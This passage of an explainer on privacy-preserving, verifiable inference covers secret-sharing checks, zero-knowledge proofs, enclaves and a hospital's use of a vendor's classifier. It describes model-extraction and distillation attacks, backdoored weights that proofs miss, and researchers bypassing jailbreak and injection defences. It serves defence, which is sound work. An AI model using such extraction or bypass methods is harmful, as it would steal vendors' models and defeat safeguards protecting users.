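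For a model with about 32,000 weights, Sperling and Kulkarni put the chance of failure at 1.51 × 10^−28, while the tests reduce the number of inputs that fit in a batch by only 0.2%.

A patient host might do better than that figure suggests by replacing just one number per query. If tests fill 0.2% of the places, each replacement has a 99.8% chance of missing them all, and the host would obtain about 500 weights on average before being caught. The vendor loses little, provided that it stops serving that host and analyst after the first failed check.

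### Hardware that only signs

Adding tags to every step of a protocol is hard for its designers. *CRYPTFLOW* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) avoids this with a technique called Aramis, one of the first working defences against malicious parties for large neural networks. Each party runs a semi-honest protocol inside a hardware module that signs its outgoing messages. The other parties use the signatures to check that the right code produced the messages.

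The hardware doesn't need to keep anything secret, because the data are already split into shares. An operator or attacker who reads everything inside the module gains nothing. But an attacker who can forge the module's signatures can cheat without being caught.

On three servers, the image-recognition network ResNet50 took about 30 seconds with semi-honest security and less than two minutes with Aramis. In tests by Kumar and colleagues, the slowdown ranged from 25% to a factor of three. They estimated that purely cryptographic protection would have been at least ten times slower than Aramis.

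### Tying the shares to a published model

All these methods ensure that the servers compute correctly on whatever weights the vendor supplied. To show which weights those are, the vendor can publish a commitment to its model before the service starts. The simplest commitment is a hash of all the weights together with a long random number. The vendor can't later find different weights with the same hash, and the random number stops outsiders from testing whether the weights belong to a particular open model. If an independent laboratory has tested the model behind that commitment, the hospital can ask for the same model.

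The hospital can't recompute the hash because it has only one share of each weight. The vendor can instead use a commitment that lets it prove the value of a chosen combination of the weights. Suppose the model has three weights, 7, 3 and 4. After the vendor has published the commitment and shared the weights, the hospital picks the random multipliers 12, 5 and 30. The combination is 12 × 7 + 5 × 3 + 30 × 4 = 219, or 17 modulo 101. The servers can work out shares of this number without exchanging messages. They combine the shares to reveal it, and the vendor proves that the committed weights also give 17. If the vendor had shared 8 instead of 7, the servers would have got 29. A wrong model has a 1 in 101 chance of passing, and practically none if the modulus is a large prime.

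Opening the combination reveals one equation about the weights. To avoid this, the vendor commits to an extra random number, shares it along with the weights, and has the servers add it to the combination. Each check needs a new random number.

The parties need to do this only once per model version if the shares carry tags. From then on, the vendor can't alter its server's share without failing the MAC check. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which deals with proofs about training, preparing such a commitment took 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. For the vendor's model, that would be about a quarter of an hour.

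If outside hosts hold the shares, a disk error or an intruder might change the vendor's weights. Cao, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-preserving and verifiable convolution neural network inference and training in cloud computing*, designed a check for three servers with replicated shares. The model owner attaches an authenticator, similar to a tag, to the shares of each group of weights before uploading them. The owner or a user can then challenge the servers to prove that they still have the same shares. The servers mask their replies with random numbers so that a user can't work out the weights from the replies.

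This catches small changes that ordinary test questions might miss, and it protects the vendor against its hosts. It does little to protect the hospital against the vendor, because the vendor creates the authenticators and can produce valid ones even if it uploads the wrong model.

### Authenticated inputs

The same technique can tie the analyst's input to a real note. The hospital's record system could sign a commitment to each note when a doctor saves it, and the servers could check their shares of the note against that commitment before running the model. An employee could then no longer submit invented text to probe the weights. Yao observed that a participant can always pretend to have a different input, but doing so here would require forging a signature.

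The signature shows only that the note came from the record system, where a doctor may have typed something false. The hospital also needs a way to sign its invented test notes, and the vendor may want to limit how many of these it accepts.

### Proving that an answer came from the committed weights

A zero-knowledge proof of inference goes further than a check at installation. It proves that some set of weights matches the published commitment, and that running the public architecture with those weights on a given input produces a given output (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026, *Hollow-LLM Attack*). Anyone can check the proof later without seeing the weights.

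Many of these systems use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a very long sum without adding it up. Suppose the prover has committed to the numbers 1, 1, 3 and 6 and claims that they add up to 11. The formula 1 + 2*x* + 3*xy* gives these four numbers when *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1.

1. The prover adds up the formula for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, which leaves 2 + 7*x*, and sends this. The verifier checks that its values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1, which are 2 and 9, add up to 11.
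2. The verifier picks a random *x*, say 5, which makes 2 + 7*x* equal to 37. The prover puts *x* = 5 into the formula and sends 11 + 15*y*. The verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 11 and 26, add up to 37.
3. The verifier picks a random *y*, say 4, which gives 71. The prover uses the commitment to prove that the formula gives 71 at *x* = 5 and *y* = 4.

A prover that claims 12 has to start with a false expression, such as 2 + 8*x*. Two different straight lines meet in at most one point, so a random *x* almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim to prove in the next step. It fails when it finally has to open the commitment.

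Checking four numbers this way takes longer than adding them up. But each additional step doubles the number of values covered, so a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes only 24 steps. Softmax and other non-linear functions need other techniques, usually proofs that each result appears in a public table.

The prover's messages are sums of the secret numbers, so they leak information unless the system masks them with random numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) omits this protection and estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 proofs. A hospital processing 200 notes a day, with one proof per note, would reach that number in 100 days.

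### How large a model anyone can prove

Proofs have recently begun to cover models of commercial size. Qu, Sun and colleagues worked with GPT-2 in *zkGPT* (2025). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which handles a model with 400.7 billion weights, of which 16 billion are active for each token. Most of the figures below come from Solberg's and Song's papers. The figures for zkLLM on the 7-billion-weight model come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026).

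| System | Model | Time to prove | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 22 s | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 6.5 min | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 13 min | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 1.5 min for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion weights | 3.7 min for 24 texts of 1,024 tokens | Yes |
| FlashProve-Next | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.5 min, checking random samples | Yes |

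Llama-2-7B is the closest match for the hospital. Its proof is 183 kB, and the hospital could verify it in 2.4 seconds. A laptop can generate proofs for very small models. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) reports a proving time of 14 seconds for a language model with 250,000 weights, compared with 237 seconds for an older tool, ezkl.

Proving a computation still takes far longer than running it. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long as its own inference software. According to Song, FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long per GPU as an ordinary service takes to read in the same text.

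The systems' proofs also differ in what they cover. By default, a FlashProve proof covers only the single most likely next token, and the check does not detect that someone has cut a reply short. A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including any random choice of words and the point where the model stopped, but it applies to a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. On a standard collection of texts, this version's most likely next word matched the original's in 86.3% of positions, so a hospital should test the version that the proof covers.

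Private inference already uses whole numbers, which should make it easier to combine with proofs of the computation. But the servers' efficient truncation method rounds up or down at random, so an honest run could fail a proof that allows only one result for each rounding step, unless the servers switch to exact truncation.

### Proving only samples

Song saves work by proving only a random selection of the steps. If half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 40 random samples all miss it is 1 in 2^40, about 1 in a trillion. The system takes 105 samples in each of three groups, because a dishonest provider could keep preparing new proofs in private until the selection missed the errors. At the default setting, a provider could still skip just under half of the work in every reply and pass the check.

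Song also describes a system that proved 5 of the 163 blocks of Llama-2-70B in 21 minutes, without hiding the weights.

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes an even lighter method. The provider commits to all intermediate values, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals those along randomly chosen paths through the network. The client checks them in 12 milliseconds. But the client must also see the weights along each path, so each check would reveal part of the vendor's model.

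### Who can write the proof

In all these systems, the prover sees both the weights and the text. In the hospital's case, nobody does.

The servers can write the proof together from their shares. *Confidential and Verifiable Machine Learning Delegations on the Cloud* (Wu, Homsi and Zhang, 2024) describes such a system, built around the sumcheck protocol. The prover's messages are sums, and each server can do most of the adding on its own shares. The servers then combine their results into one proof, and no server has to see the complete weights or data.

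For matrix products, the proof adds very little work. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 69 billion multiplications, whereas the work for the proof grows only with the number of entries, about 17 million in each matrix. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the proof took 2% of the total time.

Their complete runs were on tiny networks. A three-layer network for recognising handwritten digits took 2.6 seconds, including the private inference, which was 88 times as fast as the best earlier method. LeNet, an early image-recognition network with tens of thousands of weights, took 288 seconds on three servers. The hospital's model is about 100,000 times as large as LeNet.

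With a joint proof, the data remain secret as long as one server is honest, and the proof is reliable even if every server cheats. Tags lack the second guarantee, because servers that collude can reconstruct the key and forge them. This guarantee matters if two outside companies run the servers, or if a regulator or a court needs evidence. It matters less to a hospital that runs server B itself, because the hospital knows that at least one server is honest.

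### Testing whether the model is any good

A perfect proof can certify a useless model. Dong, Weng and colleagues, in *Fusion* (2023), point out that protocols secure against malicious parties don't stop a server from supplying a low-quality model. Their answer is to hide test questions among the real ones. Their client is honest, and their server may be malicious:

1. The client makes several copies of each real query.
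2. It adds public samples for which it already knows the right answers.
3. It shuffles everything and runs the whole batch under an ordinary semi-honest protocol.
4. It accepts the results only if the model does well enough on the public samples and all copies of each query get the same answer.

The server can't see which inputs are which. To falsify one answer without detection, it has to change every copy of one query in the same way and change nothing else. With 512 queries and five copies of each, there are about 900 trillion ways to choose five of the 2,560 inputs, and only 512 of those choices pick all five copies of one query. A random choice therefore succeeds about once in 1.8 trillion attempts, before counting the public samples. This is within the designers' stated limit of 2^−40, about 1 in 1.1 trillion.

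Fusion was 48 times as fast as LevioSA, a protocol that uses cryptography to protect against malicious parties, and used about a thirtieth of the traffic. On a long-distance connection, inference with ResNet50 took 8.7 minutes and used 10.1 GiB of traffic.

The hospital could manage with fewer copies. With 200 notes and three copies of each, someone cheating at random would escape detection about once in 179,000 attempts. With the small classifier and FuseFSS, the processing time and the total key size for a day's notes would triple, to 34 minutes and 8.2 TB. A single mismatch doesn't prove fraud, because truncation rounds at random and copies of a borderline note may get different answers even without cheating.

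The hospital needs to choose its test notes carefully. With 100 notes, a model that is right 90% of the time will typically score between 87% and 93%. The hospital would notice if the vendor switched to a model that is right 80% of the time, but not one that is right 88% of the time. Narrowing the typical range to between 89% and 91% would take about 900 notes. Public samples may also have been in the model's training data, so unpublished notes with answers checked by the hospital's own pharmacists would be a fairer test.

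Keeping the user's questions secret makes it easier to check the model, because a provider that can't read the questions can't treat test questions differently. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that private inference makes verification possible with little computation.

### What no commitment can show

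A commitment fixes the weights, but a valid proof doesn't show that the model is as powerful as its size suggests. Gong and colleagues found that a provider can build a large model that does no more than a much smaller one and still produce valid proofs. The hospital should therefore pay for accuracy on its own notes, not for the number of weights.

The weights might also contain a backdoor, such as one that makes the model answer "no" to any note that contains a rare phrase. Proofs would confirm that "no" is the committed model's answer. Copies of the note would all get the same answer, and random test notes would almost certainly not contain the phrase. To find the backdoor, someone would have to examine the model itself, which the vendor could allow at an independent laboratory before it publishes the commitment.

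A commitment also doesn't show that the vendor trained the model lawfully. Proofs about training are becoming feasible. In *zkLLMPoT*, the proving time for a test on 512 tokens rose from 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. But even a complete proof of which data went into a model couldn't show that the vendor had permission to use that data, which still has to be established through contracts and auditors.

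### Which checks the hospital should use

Tags should come first, because they protect the vendor's weights from a dishonest hospital employee and the hospital's notes and answers from a dishonest vendor. The vendor should also publish a commitment and prove, once per version, that the shares match it. With both in place, the hospital can do without copies of its notes and needs only a steady supply of test notes, perhaps ten a day, or 900 in three months. A joint proof can wait until someone outside the arrangement asks for evidence.

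The hospital can add test notes by itself, but the other checks need the vendor's cooperation. *From Models to Services* found that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider on their own. The hospital therefore has to require them in the contract.

| Check | What it catches | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Tags on shares | Any changed value, unless the cheater has the dealer's help | About 4 times the storage and triples, and twice the traffic for opened values |
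| Comparing replicated shares | A false share from one of three servers | Almost nothing, but multiplications need a separate check |
| Signing hardware | Any departure from the protocol, unless someone can forge the signatures | 25% to 3 times the running time |
| Test inputs under homomorphic encryption | A host that returns weights instead of answers | 0.2% of the batch capacity for a small model |
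| Commitment checked against the shares | A swapped model at installation | About 15 minutes per version to prepare the commitment |
| Authenticators on stored shares | Weights that change after the upload | One-time preparation and occasional challenges |
| Signed notes | Invented inputs | Changes to the hospital's record system |
| Zero-knowledge proof by one prover | An answer that didn't come from the committed weights | 41 to 93 times the ordinary computation, and the prover sees the notes |
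| Joint proof from shares | The same, even if all servers cheat | 288 s for a network with tens of thousands of weights |
| Hidden test notes | A poor model | One extra run per test note |
| Copies of real notes | Answers changed one at a time | 3 to 5 times as many runs |

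## Limiting what the answers reveal

The checks in the previous section make sure that the analyst gets the committed model's true answer, but an analyst can use true answers to copy the model. Suppose the vendor sells a simple risk score that multiplies ten numbers about a patient by ten secret weights and adds a secret offset. An analyst who sends ten zeros gets back the offset, say 4. If they then change the first number to 1 and get 11, the first weight must be 7, and nine more queries give the other nine weights. Eleven exact answers reveal the whole model, even though every server followed the protocol and no share leaked.

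The analyst can also use ordinary-looking inputs. The records of eleven real patients give eleven equations, which the analyst can solve for the eleven unknowns unless one equation follows from the others.

### Copying a neural network

The non-linear steps make a neural network harder to solve, but ReLU puts a bend in the output that an attacker can look for. For example, the output of a network that computes 3 × ReLU(2*x* − 6) is 0 until *x* reaches 3, then rises by 6 for every further unit. An attacker who finds the bend and measures the slope can recover 6 × ReLU(*x* − 3), which is the same function. In a larger network, each neuron adds its own bend, and the change of slope there reveals that neuron's weights up to a scale factor. The attacker can then undo the first layer and start on the second.

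Cryptanalysts have copied small image-recognition networks this way, but they needed very precise answers and had to be able to send any numbers as input. A language model accepts only tokens, and the GELU activation function is smooth, so it has no bends to find. *From Models to Services* covers 25 kinds of attack on language-model services. Only two of them copy the model, and neither recovers all its weights.

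One of the two recovers the final layer, which turns the model's hidden numbers into a score for each word in the vocabulary. In a model with one hidden number, three words and final weights of 2, 6 and 4, a hidden number of 1.5 gives scores of 3, 9 and 6, and a hidden number of −1 gives −2, −6 and −4. The ratio is always 1 : 3 : 2, so the scores reveal the layer's weights up to scale. With LLaMA-7B's dimensions, every list of 32,000 scores is a weighted sum of the same 4,096 basic lists. About 4,100 score lists are enough to work out the final layer, up to an unknown mixing of its columns.

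In 2024, Carlini and colleagues did this to commercial OpenAI models for less than $20, and estimated that doing it to gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000. They relied on the service returning log-probabilities or letting users raise the scores of chosen words. According to *From Models to Services*, providers then restricted both features.

The hospital's vendor would be vulnerable to the same attack if its servers returned full lists of scores. At one list per note and 200 notes a day, collecting enough lists would take three weeks. If the servers returned a list for every token of a 100-token answer, 41 notes would be enough. The attacker would get about 131 million weights, which is less than 2% of the model and far too few to run it, but perhaps enough to show which open model the vendor started from.

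### Training a copy on the answers

The other attack, distillation, needs only the model's text output. Someone sends the model many prompts and trains a second model on the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions, and competitors can do it without permission. Early research suggested the threat was limited. Gudibande and colleagues, cited in the same survey, found that imitating models mostly picked up the original's style and rarely its knowledge or abilities.

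Companies have since reported distillation on a much larger scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

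In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy. Anthropic is an interested party, and it counts exchanges without measuring how much they improved the rival models. Still, companies would be unlikely to pay for millions of answers if their models learned only style from them.

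Some campaigns target the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes one that had begun by early July 2026. The operators manipulated the model into repeating text that OpenAI normally withholds, without breaking any encryption. OpenAI linked part of the activity to Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it did so without hard evidence.

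At 200 notes a day, the hospital would need two years to collect as many answers as DeepSeek did, and 178 years to match MiniMax. Training a copy to do only one job takes far fewer answers. After a year of ordinary use, the hospital would have 73,000 notes labelled "yes" or "no", which might be enough to train its own small classifier for drug reactions. No technical check could identify those queries as improper, so the contract has to specify what the hospital may do with the answers.

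### What answers reveal about people

A model is often more confident about records it was trained on than about new ones. A membership inference attack uses this difference to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. If the vendor trained its model on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis.

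MPC changes the answers slightly because it approximates softmax, but these changes don't reliably hide whether a record was in the training data. In *SIGuard*, Wang, Liu and colleagues tested five attacks against four such approximations, using equal numbers of members and non-members so that random guessing would be right half the time. On Location30, a dataset of places that people visited, the best attack was right 99.26% of the time against the ordinary model and 99.06% against CRYPTEN's version. With SecureML's cruder softmax, the best result on a set of small photographs rose from 60.48% to 86.56%.

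These were classifiers that returned a confidence score for every category. Large language models leak less about most of their training data. A large evaluation described in *From Models to Services* found that attacks on pretraining data did barely better than guessing, and that many earlier successes came from other differences between the texts that were in the training data and the texts that weren't. Fine-tuning data is at greater risk because there is less of it and it contains more repetition, so a vendor that fine-tuned its model on another hospital's notes should be most concerned about those notes.

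The answers also reveal information about the analyst's own patients to anyone else who reads them. A written explanation may quote the note. Full scores can expose the note too, since Morris and colleagues reconstructed prompts from next-token probabilities alone. Even totals can reveal one patient's result. If the hospital publishes 14 reactions on Monday and 15 on Tuesday after adding only one patient, readers can tell that the new patient had a reaction. The hospital should therefore receive only the output, without explanations or full scores, and add noise to any statistics it publishes.

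### Returning less

The simplest defence is to have the servers pick the highest-scoring output while everything is still secret-shared, and send the analyst only that output. A "yes" or "no" carries at most one bit. A 100-token answer carries about 1,500 bits, while a single list of 32,000 scores at 64 bits each carries about 2 million.

Returning only "yes" or "no" slows copying but doesn't prevent it. An attacker who knows one input that gets "yes" and another that gets "no" can test the midpoint between them, then repeatedly halve the interval where the answer changes. Twenty such queries locate the boundary to within a millionth of the original distance. Ten boundary points determine the ten-input risk score up to an overall scale, so the attacker needs 200 labels instead of the 11 exact answers, and the hospital sends 200 notes in a day.

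Without confidence scores, the analyst can't judge a doubtful answer. Wang and colleagues defend the scores because they help users decide whether to accept a result or ask a person to review it. The servers could return "unsure" as a third answer when the score falls between two fixed limits. The analyst must not be able to choose those limits for each query, because ten queries about one note would then reveal its score to within a thousandth.

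Returning a sampled word also hides the scores from someone who asks only once, but an attacker who sends the same note 10,000 times and counts the answers can estimate a word's probability to within about half a percentage point. Sampling can give the analyst different answers to the same note.

Rounding is easy to compute on secret shares and removes only small distinctions between cases. In the risk score, however, an attacker can recover the lost digits by sending 1,000 instead of 1, so rounding needs a limit on the size of the inputs.

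The vendor can also withhold the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026) says it is important to protect exact reasoning traces. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) objects that customers pay for this text and need it to notice when an automated process goes wrong. A pharmacist checking a flagged note would have a similar objection.

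None of these restrictions will stop a determined competitor who can collect enough answers. *DistillGuard* (2026) tested defences that work on a model's output and found them generally insufficient against distillation.

### SIGuard: noise that keeps the label

Wang and colleagues wanted to keep returning confidence scores without revealing who was in the training data. Their system, SIGuard, runs on three servers with replicated shares, after the private model has computed its scores and before anyone opens them. The model owner also gives the servers shares of a small network that imitates an attacker. The network returns a positive number if a list of scores looks like one from a training record and a negative number otherwise.

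The servers then look for noise to add to the scores. They start with none and adjust it step by step, with three aims:

- to bring the imitation attacker's result close to zero, where it can't tell
- to keep the same category on top
- to change the scores as little as possible

Adding noise to the scores might change an answer of 97% "yes" to 70% "yes". The servers do this on secret shares, so they learn neither the scores nor the noise.

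The method comes from MemGuard, an earlier defence for ordinary services, which stops adjusting as soon as it has found good noise. Under MPC, stopping early would leak information, because a server can count the steps. On Texas100, a dataset of hospital records, no training record took more than 160 steps, so a higher count proved that a record was not in the training data. SIGuard therefore always takes the same number of steps. Wang and colleagues used larger steps to cut each round of adjustment from 300 steps to 10, and each answer takes three rounds.

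The SIGuard paper measures how often several attacks were right with and without SIGuard. The first attack in the table trains a network to recognise records from the model's training data. LiRA tests statistically whether the model's confidence on a record fits one it was trained on.

| Data | Trained network, without → with SIGuard | LiRA, without → with SIGuard |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 57.60% → 50.30% | 61.95% → 44.05% |
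| CIFAR-100 (photographs) | 68.85% → 54.45% | 82.55% → 67.20% |
| Location30 (places visited) | 98.93% → 51.86% | 71.73% → 71.00% |
| Texas100 (hospital records) | 78.00% → 53.90% | 72.70% → 72.55% |

SIGuard nearly defeats the kind of attack it imitates, but it has little effect on LiRA on the two datasets about people. The 44.05% accuracy is less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who reversed every guess would be right 55.95% of the time. SIGuard does better against attackers who label a record as a member only when they are nearly certain. On Location30, with one non-member in a thousand wrongly labeled as a member, LiRA identified almost 10% of members without SIGuard and fewer than 1% with it.

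For ten categories, SIGuard took 1.09 seconds on a local network. On a 100 Mbit/s connection with a 20 ms delay, it took 126 seconds. The servers exchanged only about 5 MB, so they spent nearly all of that time waiting for messages to arrive. SIGuard would not work on a language model's full scores, because each step uses a table with an entry for every pair of categories, and a 32,000-word vocabulary would require about a billion entries.

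SIGuard never changes the predicted label, so accuracy stays the same. But the analyst can no longer trust the confidence scores, which were the reason for returning more than the label. SIGuard also doesn't protect against model extraction or against membership attacks that use only labels. For the hospital, returning "yes", "no" or "unsure" would be simpler and take less computation.

### Noise with a guarantee

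SIGuard's protection rests on experiments. Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit instead. If *D* and *D*′ are two sets of training data that differ in one record, then for any set *S* of possible answers, the noisy system *M* must satisfy

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*).

A smaller ε gives more privacy. With ε = 0.1, an answer that has a 20% chance without a patient's record has at most a 22.1% chance with it. A common method is to add random noise to the result, with an average size of *s*/ε, where *s* is the most that one record can change the result.

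With a single model, one record could in principle change a score from 0 to 1, so ε = 0.1 would require noise with an average size of 10, which would hide the answer. PRICURE, which Jarin tested with up to 100 model owners, avoids this by having the models vote. One patient's record affects only one model, and so only one vote, and the system's trusted aggregator adds noise to the vote totals before picking the winner.

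In tests with models that predicted patients' length of stay from intensive-care records, noise with ε = 0.1 reduced the accuracy of a membership attack from 61.18% to 52.1%. If the noise is too large, the analyst gets less accurate answers. With 50 models classifying handwritten digits, 92.6% of the answers were right at ε = 0.05, but only 55.53% at ε = 0.03, which adds more noise. Classifying one image with the 50 models also took 773 seconds, about ten times as long as 50 runs of a single model at the speed Jarin measured.

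The accuracy at ε = 0.05 looks too high. If one record can change one vote, the formula requires noise averaging 20 votes, which in a choice among ten digits would overturn even a unanimous vote of 50 more than a third of the time. The actual noise was probably smaller and the guarantee correspondingly weaker. The stated ε also covers only one answer. In the simplest accounting, the ε values add up, so 200 answers at 0.05 give a total of 10. At that total, the limit on the ratio is about 22,000, which provides almost no protection.

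Servers A and B could each add noise to their own share, so that no aggregator has to see the answers. But the hospital runs B and could subtract B's noise, so A's noise would have to be enough on its own.

A vendor with one model does better to add noise during training, which needs no change to the protocol. This can also reduce accuracy. When Wang and colleagues trained an image classifier this way, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.73% to 44.36%. Fine-tuning a language model with differential privacy has worked much better, and *From Models to Services* reports results close to ordinary fine-tuning on several tasks. Adding noise during training protects the people in the training data but leaves the weights as easy to copy as before.

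### Query budgets

Since every attack on the weights needs many answers, the vendor can limit how many it gives. Server A counts the hospital's queries and stops taking part once they reach the daily limit, which it can do without knowing what the notes say. A limit of 250 would cover 200 notes, the test notes and some repeats. The analyst would run out of queries on an unusually busy day, or when the hospital wants to go through ten years of old records.

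*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) distinguishes how many queries an attacker makes from how many different prompts they have. The servers could count repeated notes by computing a keyed hash of each note on shares and opening only the hash. Equal hashes show that someone has sent the same note twice. Counting repeats would stop the simplest way of estimating a sampled word's probability, but an attacker could avoid a match by changing one comma in the note, which produces a new hash.

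A budget also has to apply to a real organisation, because a customer could otherwise get around it by opening many accounts. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that Anthropic closed. Fraudulent accounts are difficult to create in the hospital's arrangement, because every customer signs a contract and runs a server. A service on outside hosts that accepts anyone with a credit card would have the same problem as Anthropic.

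### When the vendor can't read the queries

Ordinary providers use budgets but also look for patterns across prompts and accounts. Anthropic says that a single distillation prompt may look harmless, but that the attack becomes apparent when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It traced the campaigns partly through network addresses, payment methods and timing. With private inference, the vendor has only some of these signals.

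| Signal | Can the vendor still see it? |
|---|---|
| Account, payment method and network address | Yes |
| Number and timing of queries | Yes, unless the hospital sends fixed batches |
| Length of the notes | Only the padded length |
| Repeated or similar wording | Only if the servers check for it on shares |
| Subject of the prompts and answers | Only if a classifier runs inside the protocol |

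The padding and fixed batches that protect patients also hide the patterns that would reveal an attacker. The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. A medical service can't do that, because an altered answer sent to a wrongly suspected user could harm a patient. If the vendor has promised proofs of correct inference, the altered answers would also fail verification.

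The vendor also cannot detect misuse, because it cannot see what customers ask. If it offered a general-purpose model this way, a customer could ask the model for help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and nobody else would know.

One remedy is to run a safety classifier on the shares as well. It produces a secret-shared bit, 1 for an acceptable query and 0 for a forbidden one, and the servers multiply the answer by it. A forbidden query then returns zeros, and only the analyst learns that it was blocked. A classifier the size of BERT-base would add about 3.4 seconds and 13.7 GB of keys to a yes-or-no answer, which takes SIGMA 23 seconds. The servers could also count the forbidden queries over a month and reveal only whether the count had passed an agreed limit.

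The case against such checks is strong in a hospital, where notes about overdoses, poisons and self-harm are normal and may look like misuse. In ordinary use, an improved version of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, which for 200 notes a day would mean about five extra refusals a week. If the vendor also sees the classifier's bit for each note, it learns something about every patient. The vendor could even replace the safety classifier with one that recognises HIV, and the protocol would still output the result. The hospital would need a published commitment to the classifier and an independent examiner who has seen what the classifier does.

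However, a provider that sees nothing can't ban a customer who keeps trying, or learn from the attempts that succeed. People banned from ordinary services would have a good reason to move to a private one. Distillation adds to the danger because, Anthropic argues, illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A patient attacker can also get past a hidden classifier. *From Models to Services* reports that Nasr and colleagues got past all twelve of the defences they tested against jailbreaks and injected instructions, with success rates above 90% against most of them.

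How much monitoring a private service needs therefore depends on what its model can output. The hospital's model returns only "yes", "no" or "unsure", so no prompts can make it write instructions for a weapon in one reply. For that service, verified customers and a daily budget are enough, and a classifier that inspects patients' notes would do more harm than good. The vendor of a general-purpose model that writes free text should sell private access only to organisations it has identified, run an examined classifier inside the protocol, and learn nothing from the classifier unless the monthly total passes the limit.

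## Using hardware enclaves instead of cryptography

Generating a written answer on secret shares takes hours because the servers must compute without access to the actual numbers. An enclave computes on the actual weights and user data, and relies on the processor to protect them. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and blocks access from the rest of the machine, including the operating system and its administrators. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, describes homomorphic encryption as too immature for inference at the necessary scale and speed, and uses enclaves instead.

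With an enclave, the vendor and the hospital need a secure chip and a program inside it that uses the weights and the hospital's data only to run the model. They no longer need servers that won't collude.

### From start-up to deletion

Suppose a cloud company hosts the service. The vendor encrypts its 14 GB of weights and uploads them to the company's storage, but keeps the decryption key in a key broker, a program that releases keys under fixed rules. The service then runs as follows:

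1. The machine starts a program that contains neither weights nor notes. As each piece of software loads, the hardware computes its hash, called a measurement. Changing one character of the program would change the measurement.
2. The program generates a new pair of keys, one public and one private. The hardware signs an attestation containing the measurements, the public key and a random number that the broker has just sent.
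3. The broker checks the signature, compares the measurements with those of the approved program, and encrypts the weight key with the enclave's public key. The cloud company passes this message along but can't open it.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave and loads them into a protected GPU.
5. The analyst's software requests an attestation of its own, checks it, and encrypts the note with the public key it contains.
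6. The program decrypts the note, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the analyst.
7. The program deletes the note, the answer and the intermediate values.

The random number stops the host from reusing an old attestation. Including the public key stops it from pairing a genuine attestation with its own key, which would let the host read the weights or the note.

The security of this approach depends on the chip's signature. According to NVIDIA, its Blackwell GPUs hold a private signing key that is fused into the silicon at the factory and never exposed to software or the host system. The CPU has a similar key, and certificates from the manufacturer show that both keys belong to genuine chips.

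The GPU needs protection too, because it does most of the computing. Some GPUs have a protected mode in which data enter and leave encrypted and debugging functions are off. An operator can instead attach an ordinary GPU to the enclave and block everyone else's access to it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this leaves traffic between the processor and the GPU unencrypted.

Deletion has the weakest proof of these steps. An attestation shows which program started, but no chip certifies that a note has been deleted. The analyst has to infer this by checking in the source code that the program doesn't write notes to a log or leave them in a cache. Shutting the machine down helps because the processor loses the temporary key it used to encrypt memory, and the contents are unreadable without that key.

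### What the analyst and the vendor must check

A valid attestation shows the analyst only that a real chip started a program with a certain hash. Someone still has to check what that program does. Its source code can be public because the program is a general loader that receives the secrets later. But if only the vendor builds the program from the source code, the vendor could add a line that copies the notes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a reproducible build, in which the same source code always produces an identical file. The vendor and the hospital each build the program and compare the hashes.

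Before sending any data, the analyst's software must check that the attestation is fresh, covers the GPU as well as the processor, and shows that debugging is off. It should also check which model is running. The program inside the enclave can hash the weights it has loaded and include the hash in the attestation, so the hospital can compare it with the vendor's published commitment without needing a zero-knowledge proof.

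The vendor has to make sure that the program never sends the weights out. It also has to guard the broker, since anyone who can edit the broker's rules can get the key. The cloud company's own key service is convenient, but an intruder who takes over the vendor's administrator account could approve their own machine with one edit, and the cloud company could bypass the rules. A broker on the vendor's own machine avoids both dangers, though the vendor then has to secure that machine. When someone finds a flaw in an approved program, the vendor must remove that program from the approved list at once. Otherwise, an attacker can start the old version, get the key under the broker's rules and exploit the flaw.

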